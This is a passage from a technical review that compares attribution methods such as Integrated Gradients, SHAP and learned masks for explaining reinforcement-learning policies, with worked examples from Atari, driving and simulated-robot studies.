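| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7 per cent of the students named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information. Others named the ball, which the map also highlighted in some frames. This study asked a question with a correct answer, whereas VisionMask's study asked people whether the maps helped. But all the students saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents a second time.

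The experiment is good evidence that blurring can expose a crude shortcut. It doesn't compare blurring with IG or any other method, and the agents learned by imitating an expert, not by reinforcement learning. The claim that the agents relied on the hints is also an inference from the training set-up. Scrambling the hints while a trained agent played would have tested this directly, because an agent that relied on them should play much worse.

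### An Atari console with known wiring

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, extended the idea of a known answer by rebuilding the Atari 2600 console in software, so that every step from the joystick to the screen can be inspected. They wrote two versions in different programming languages, and both exactly matched an established emulator in memory and on screen in all 64 games tested.

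The difficulty was to obtain gradients from a machine that works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. For a decision such as whether the program jumps to another instruction, Maier and colleagues compute both the exact result and a smooth approximation. The program always continues with the exact result, but the gradient comes from the approximation:

output = soft + sg(hard − soft)

Here sg means that the gradient calculation treats the expression in brackets as a constant, so the output equals the hard value but has the gradient of the soft value.

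They tried this on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon sideways. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number. As an attribution, this would mean that the joystick has no effect. When they used a smooth approximation of the position, the gradient for "right" was nonzero only at the cannon. They also ran the calculation in reverse to find which input moves the cannon right, and got +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down".

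Maier and colleagues did not rank attribution methods or test IG. IG would fail with the ordinary gradient. If the gradient is zero at every point on the path, its average is also zero, so IG would give the joystick no credit for moving the cannon. Completeness does not hold because the output changes in jumps. With the smooth approximation, IG could give a useful answer, but the scores would depend on how the researcher smoothed the jumps.

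The known answer also concerns only the console. If a trained agent were connected to it, nobody would know in advance how much the agent relied on each pixel. The console could help with attributions of the return, which depends on what the game does after each action, but Maier and colleagues leave learned agents to future work.

### A planted sensor for a walking robot

An engineer could adapt the hint pixels to locomotion by adding an eighteenth input to a walking robot with 17 sensors. The new input would give a target speed that changes to a new random value several times per episode, and the reward would depend on matching it. Just after a change, no other sensor would indicate the target, so a policy without the new input could not match it reliably. A second policy, trained as a control, would receive random numbers in the same input and a reward that doesn't depend on them.

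Planting the sensor does not show that the policy uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct answer in the data from those that influence the model's output. An attribution should identify the features that influence the output, but the engineer controls only the first kind. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and assumes that the classifier relies on the shapes. A walking policy might ignore the target and earn part of the reward by always moving at a medium speed. A low attribution for the target would then be correct.

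The engineer can check this by replacing only the target in observations recorded just after a change of target, then measuring how each torque responds. At that moment any target can occur with any body position, so the altered observations are all possible. Letting the robot walk with a false target would show whether the sensor also affects the return.

The check has to cover many observations. Suppose the balancing robot has a planted input p and the policy tanh(tilt + second tilt + rate + p). When the robot is nearly upright, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.05), raising p from 0 to 1 increases the command by 0.603. At (1, 1, 0.5), the same change adds only 0.012 because the tanh is saturated. A method that gives p equal importance at both observations therefore misses a large difference in p's effect.

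The control policy needs the same check. Beechey and colleagues argue that networks seldom ignore an input completely. If they are right, even random-number inputs may slightly affect the torques, and a small attribution to them is not necessarily a mistake.

The choice of baseline could make the test too easy for IG. If the baseline differs from the observation only in the target speed, completeness guarantees that the target's attribution equals the measured change in torque. The engineer should therefore use the same baseline they would normally use to explain the robot's behaviour, and check whether the target scores higher for the motors and observations where its measured effect is larger.

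A method that misses a large, verified effect has failed at its task. A method that finds the effect may still divide credit wrongly among the robot's other sensors, because they are linked to one another and a random target is not. In the language-model study, attributions located inserted sentiment well above chance but failed to locate deletions, so success with a planted signal may not carry over even to a closely related task. A harder test for the robot would feed the target speed into two inputs and measure the policy's response to each separately. This would show how much the network relies on each input, but it would require conflicting targets that did not occur in training.

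## Comparisons in continuous-control tasks

A short literature search found no study, in MuJoCo or elsewhere, that directly compares Integrated Gradients with a learned feature mask. Such a comparison would apply both methods to the same policy, for example one that controls a walking robot using joint angles and velocities as inputs, and put both results through the same test.

Existing comparisons each lack some part of this. XRL-Bench and the reconstruction tests by Chen and colleagues compare IG with several other methods, but their agents choose from a list of actions. Kim and Park tested several rankings on a robot arm, all based on removing inputs. The RICE experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared IG with a learned mask on simulated walking robots, but used them to rank time steps rather than sensors. The closest evidence on sensors comes from studies that mostly tested a single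 method.

### Integrated Gradients on a four-legged robot

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used IG to find out which sensors a four-legged robot needs. They trained policies for a simulated A1 robot to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. Each policy received 64 sensor inputs of nine kinds: 12 each for joint angles, joint velocities, joint torques and foot coordinates; four for foot contacts; and three each for the body's position, its linear velocity, its angular velocity and the direction of gravity relative to the body, which shows how the robot is tilted.

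The policy outputs 12 desired joint angles 25 times per second. A simpler controller then converts these into torques 1,000 times per second. The attributions therefore explain the desired angles, not the torques.

Yu and colleagues calculated the importance of each kind of input in four steps:

1. At each time step, compute IG for every input and every desired angle, with a baseline of zero and 25 points on the path.
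2. Add up the magnitudes over the 12 desired angles to get one score per input.
3. Subtract the average score over all inputs and time steps, and set any negative result to zero.
4. Add up the results over time, average them over the inputs of each kind, and express each average as a percentage of the sum for all nine kinds.

Joint angles and the direction of gravity were the most important inputs for getting up. For trotting, the most important inputs also included the body's linear velocity, and for bounding, both its linear and angular velocity. The inputs selected for each skill accounted for about 80 per cent of the total importance.

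The ranking was similar across 12 separately trained policies for each gait and 12 motions from four recovery policies. It also held on rough ground, at three different gait frequencies, and when foot contact was given as a force. The order changed within a single motion, with the direction of gravity scoring highest while the robot was turning over and the joint angles scoring highest once it stood.

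### What the 80 per cent measures

For the balancing robot, the subtraction in step 3 can change the result substantially. Suppose an episode has two observations, (1, 1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.05). The two tilt readings and the rate get IG scores of 0.395, 0.395 and 0.197 at the first observation, and 0.098, 0.098 and 0.049 at the second. The average of all six scores is 0.205. Only the two tilt scores at the first observation are above it, so tilt gets 100 per cent of the importance and the rate gets none. Without the subtraction, tilt would get 67 per cent and the rate 33 per cent.

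Averaging within each kind also affects the ranking. If each of the 12 joint velocities scored 1 and each of the three gravity components scored 2, gravity would rank first, even though the total for the joint velocities would be twice as high.

The trotting and bounding policies also received two inputs that form a clock signal, indicating the current point in the gait cycle. Yu and colleagues left the clock out of the main ranking because it isn't a sensor. When they included it, it accounted for 28 per cent of the importance in trotting and 38 per cent in bounding, more than any kind of sensor. If the proportions among the sensors stayed the same, the selected kinds' share fell to roughly 58 per cent in trotting and 50 per cent in bounding, down from 80 per cent.

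A baseline of zero makes sense for the body's velocity, where it means standing still. But the A1's knees only bend between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, so a knee angle of zero is impossible. The gravity vector can't be zero either, because its length is always 1.

With a zero baseline, IG can give a high score to an input that hardly changes. When the robot trots on level ground, the vertical component of the gravity vector stays close to −1. If a desired joint angle includes 0.4 times this component, IG gives the component a score of about −0.4 at every step, even though a fixed offset would have the same effect. With the average observation as the baseline, the score would be close to zero. This matters less when the robot is getting up, because its orientation changes a lot.

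Yu and colleagues chose IG because it satisfies a set of axioms. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and the related method DeepLIFT each violate one of them. But they didn't run these three alternatives, or a learned mask, on their policies, so the study can't show whether IG ranks a robot's sensors better than these methods do.

### Retraining with fewer sensors

To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained new policies on only the selected inputs. They measured five aspects of each skill, such as forward speed, body height and joint torque, and averaged the results relative to a policy with all the sensors:

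| Skill | Selected inputs | Number of sensor inputs | Performance relative to all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint angles, gravity | 15 | 94.7% |
| Trotting | The same plus linear velocity | 18 | 99.1% |
| Bounding | The same plus linear and angular velocity | 21 | 93.7% |

Policies trained on only the five lowest-ranked kinds of input did far worse at the gaits, with forward-speed scores of 11.7 per cent of the original policy's in trotting and 5.9 per cent in bounding. In getting up, such a policy could perform about as well as the original, but training succeeded much less often.

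The drop in speed is more informative than the averages in the table. A robot that stays level at the right height and uses little torque does well on three of the five gait measures, even if it barely moves forward.

The comparison also varied the starting poses along with the sensors. The policies with all the sensors started each training episode in a random pose, while those with selected sensors started from a few poses typical of the skill, which makes learning easier. Yu and colleagues plotted learning curves that separate the effects of the two changes, but the percentages in the table combine them.

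The experiment shows that the selected sensors were enough to learn each skill and that the remaining ones were not enough for the gaits. It doesn't show that every selected sensor was necessary, or that IG made a better selection than an engineer would have. Training policies on other sensor sets of about the same size would have tested this.

A measurement's low rank also doesn't mean the robot can do without it. The policy worked without joint velocities, but the controller that produces the torques still uses them to damp joint movement.

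Yu and colleagues also measured the correlations between inputs. For getting up, the selected inputs were correlated with all the others to varying degrees, which they took as a reason fewer sensors are enough. Foot positions, for example, follow from the joint angles, the dimensions of the legs and the tilt of the body, so a network could use the joint angles, the foot positions or both. Retraining shows whether a policy can learn the skill from only one of them, but not which the original policy used.

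### Retraining on masked pixels

Retraining is also the basis of a comparison between learned masks, gradients and perturbation. Shi and colleagues, who developed SSINet, trained new policies that saw only the pixels kept by each method, and averaged the return over five training runs. Yang and colleagues later published the same comparison with their own method, RL-in-RL, which preserves the reward instead of the action:

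| Game | RL-in-RL | SSINet | Blurring | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Both learned masks did much better than blurring and the plain gradient. The difference between the two masks is small, and neither paper reports the variation between runs. Both papers give identical numbers for SSINet, blurring and the gradient, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier result.

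All three tasks are Atari games with discrete actions. Both groups also studied driving, where the policy outputs a continuous speed and steering angle, but did not report this comparison for it. They did not include IG either.

The returns measure how useful the remaining pixels are to a new policy, but the original policy may have relied on different ones. Suppose the balancing robot's policy ignores the second tilt sensor. A mask that keeps only this sensor would be a bad explanation of that policy, but a new policy could learn to balance using the sensor alone.

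A new policy could learn to use information encoded in the mask's shape, which the frozen original policy can't learn to do. Jethani and colleagues found this problem in methods that train a selector and a predictor together.

Turning gradient and blurring maps into masks may also put them at a disadvantage. A gradient map can highlight scattered pixels that are hard to recognise as an object, even if the original policy was sensitive to those pixels.

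### Masks and driving performance

For the driving task, Shi and colleagues did test masks on the original policy. They trained SSINet with different sparsity penalties to get several masks for the same policy, and let the policy drive with each. They then compared the return with the share of the hand-marked lane lines that each mask kept and the share of the background that it removed.

On four maps, the share of the lines kept was moderately related to the return (R² between 0.27 and 0.55), while the share of the background removed was hardly related to it (R² below 0.09). The product of the two shares was more strongly related to the return (R² between 0.50 and 0.76). Shi and colleagues concluded that the car drives well only if the mask both keeps the lines and removes the background.

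This relationship can't hold for every mask. A mask that keeps the whole image removes no background, so the product is zero, but the policy drives exactly as it did without a mask. The relationship may hold among masks that already hide much of the image, where a few remaining patches of background could disrupt the policy's driving.

Shi and colleagues also used the masks to explain why a policy trained with PPO drove better than policies trained with SAC and TD3. The masks for the SAC and TD3 policies kept nearly all the lines but also much of the background. On a difficult corner, the masks of a failing policy shifted from the white edge line to the grass and a lake. This suggests that the background distracted the policies, which could be tested by changing the background in the simulator while keeping the road the same.

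Yang and colleagues changed the simulated road by removing one lane line at a time, and they tested the original policy rather than a retrained one.

Their masks can also differ with the time horizon, even for the same policy and image. When they matched the rewards over ten steps instead of one, the mask still highlighted the white lines, but further ahead along the road.

### SHAP importance and lost return

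Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the inputs that matter most for the action also matter most for the return. They used six tasks with continuous actions. One is landing a spacecraft on the moon, and the other five are MuJoCo tasks in which simulated robots must move forward as fast as possible.

They computed the scores with KernelSHAP. This method runs the policy with random sets of known features and fills in the missing features from recorded observations, as in marginal removal. It then fits a linear model to the results, and the model's coefficients are approximate Shapley values. To get one importance score per input, Engelhardt and colleagues combined the scores φᵢⱼ of input i for each action dimension j:

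FIᵢ = (1/A) Σⱼ mean|φᵢⱼ| / σ(aⱼ)

Here A is the number of action dimensions, the mean is over 1,000 observations, and σ(aⱼ) is the standard deviation of the commands in dimension j. Dividing by σ(aⱼ) prevents a motor with a large range from dominating the score. It also gives equal weight to a motor that hardly moves and one that produces most of the movement.

Engelhardt and colleagues then hid one input at a time by fixing it at its average value, and let the agent act for 100 episodes. If importance for the action predicts importance for the return, hiding a high-ranked input should lead to a low return. The correlation between the two should then be strongly negative:

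| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Return with all inputs (standard deviation) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 278.5 (29.3) | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 353.5 (2.4) | −0.91 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,659.9 (6.3) | −0.04 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470.0 (13.5) | −0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098.5 (107.4) | −0.53 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,966.7 (809.7) | −0.56 |

SHAP importance was a good guide in the two simplest tasks, a weaker one in three others and useless in Hopper. Each correlation comes from a single agent, with one data point per input. With 17 inputs, HalfCheetah's correlation has a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.81 to −0.07, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

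In the videos of the worst failures, where hiding a low-ranked input led to a very low return, the robot fell over or reached a state in which the simulator ends the episode. The two measures may therefore differ because an input can change the torques only slightly on average but still be essential for keeping the robot upright.

The SHAP values may still be right, because they explain the action in situations the agent normally encounters, while the test measures the return after the agent has gone without an input for a whole episode. By then the agent may have reached situations that never appeared in the data used to compute the SHAP values. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failure would make the robot fall should therefore test each failure directly.

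### What Hopper shows about retraining

Hopper is a one-legged robot. Hiding any one of its 11 inputs caused almost the same drastic loss of return. The returns differed so little that no ranking of the inputs could have predicted them well.

To see whether the task requires every input, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each with one input set to zero from the start. None of the new agents matched the original, but in eight of the 11 cases they reached a return of around 3,000 or more. Only the agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity did clearly worse.

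The original Hopper policy thus depended on inputs that a new policy could largely do without. Judging it only by retraining would have made most of its inputs seem dispensable, so retraining is a poor test of what an existing policy relies on. The same caution applies to the selected sensors of the four-legged robot and to the Atari policies trained on masked pixels.

Hiding inputs one at a time can miss their combined importance. Engelhardt and colleagues found that an agent could often cope without any one of several inputs but failed completely when all of those inputs were hidden together. They suggest that interactions between features might also explain why SHAP importance sometimes fails to predict the loss of return.

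Average returns can also hide important differences. In Swimmer, the agent moves forward by coordinating two rotating joints. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of its front tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, so the average return described neither outcome. Without the angle, the agent can't always tell which side the tip is on. It keeps swimming if it guesses correctly and stops moving otherwise.

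### Choosing and reading SHAP values

KernelSHAP also requires choosing recorded observations to fill in the missing features. Engelhardt and colleagues compared sets of one to 100 observations with a reference set of 1,000. Even five were enough to keep the error well below the typical variation in the scores. Errors were smaller when they clustered the recorded observations and used the cluster centres than when they drew observations at random. In Walker2d, their fitted curves imply an error of about 0.02 standard deviations of the action with 100 cluster centres and 0.05 with 100 random observations.

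The test shows that a small set gives nearly the same scores as a large one, which is useful in practice because computing the SHAP values for 1,000 observations could take hours. But both sets produce impossible combinations of sensor readings, so their agreement can't show whether marginal removal suits a robot with linked sensors.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against misreading plots of SHAP values over time. In Swimmer, the score of one velocity input for the first joint switched abruptly from positive to negative because the command to the joint had switched direction. The scores add up to the difference between the command and the average command, so they have to switch with it. The input remained an important contributor throughout, although the plot might seem to show a sudden change in how the agent uses it.

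They tested only SHAP on these agents, not IG or learned masks. The correlations therefore show how well SHAP importance predicts lost return, but not whether another method would predict it better.

### Other control tasks

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses gradients and SHAP to explain a controller for an industrial compressed-air system. It averages SHAP values over many observations to find the most important inputs, such as pressure, and plots each input's score against the input's value to check whether the controller responds in a physically plausible way. It also breaks down single decisions, which can help with unusual cases and debugging.

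Gradients and SHAP can disagree here without either being wrong. For example, when a compressor is already running at its limit, saturation brings the gradient close to zero. A plausible attribution plot is a useful check on the controller, but changing the pressure and measuring the response gives stronger evidence of fidelity.

Qian and colleagues tested ReShap, which combines SHAP with simple models that imitate a policy, on two Atari games and a task from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics simulator. ReShap is designed for agents that choose between discrete actions, so these tests provide little evidence about continuous torques. However, one result is relevant to any use of SHAP. An agent that repeated a single action in MsPacman got negligible SHAP values because its action never differed from its average. IG with a zero baseline could still give large scores for a robot that applies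 a constant torque, if the policy would produce a different torque from an input of all zeros.

Beylier and colleagues studied continuous control using a simulated arm with 26 muscles. Like the test with the four-legged robot, theirs relied on training new agents, in this case with moving buttons.

### The main tests side by side

| Task | Policy | Methods | Target | Removal operator | Test | Seeds or runs | Result |
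|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: getting up, trotting, bounding (Yu and colleagues) | SAC, 12 desired joint angles | IG | Magnitudes summed over all desired angles | Zero baseline | Train new policies on selected inputs | IG on 4 recovery policies and 12 per gait | 93.7 to 99.1% of the original performance |
| Driving (Shi and colleagues) | PPO, speed and steering | SSINet | Whole action | Pixels multiplied by mask weights | Original policy drives with masked images | 15 episodes per map | Higher return than without a mask on 9 of 10 maps |
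| Driving (Yang and colleagues) | PPO, speed and steering | SSINet and RL-in-RL | Whole action and reward, respectively | Pixels multiplied by mask weights | Original policy drives with one lane line removed | 100 seeds | Large loss only without the right line, which both masks highlighted |
| Lunar Lander and five MuJoCo tasks (Engelhardt and colleagues) | TD3 or TQC, 2 to 8 action dimensions | KernelSHAP | Scaled magnitudes averaged over action dimensions | Values from recorded observations | Original policy acts with one input fixed at its average | One agent per task, 100 episodes per hidden input | Correlation with return from −0.91 to −0.04 |
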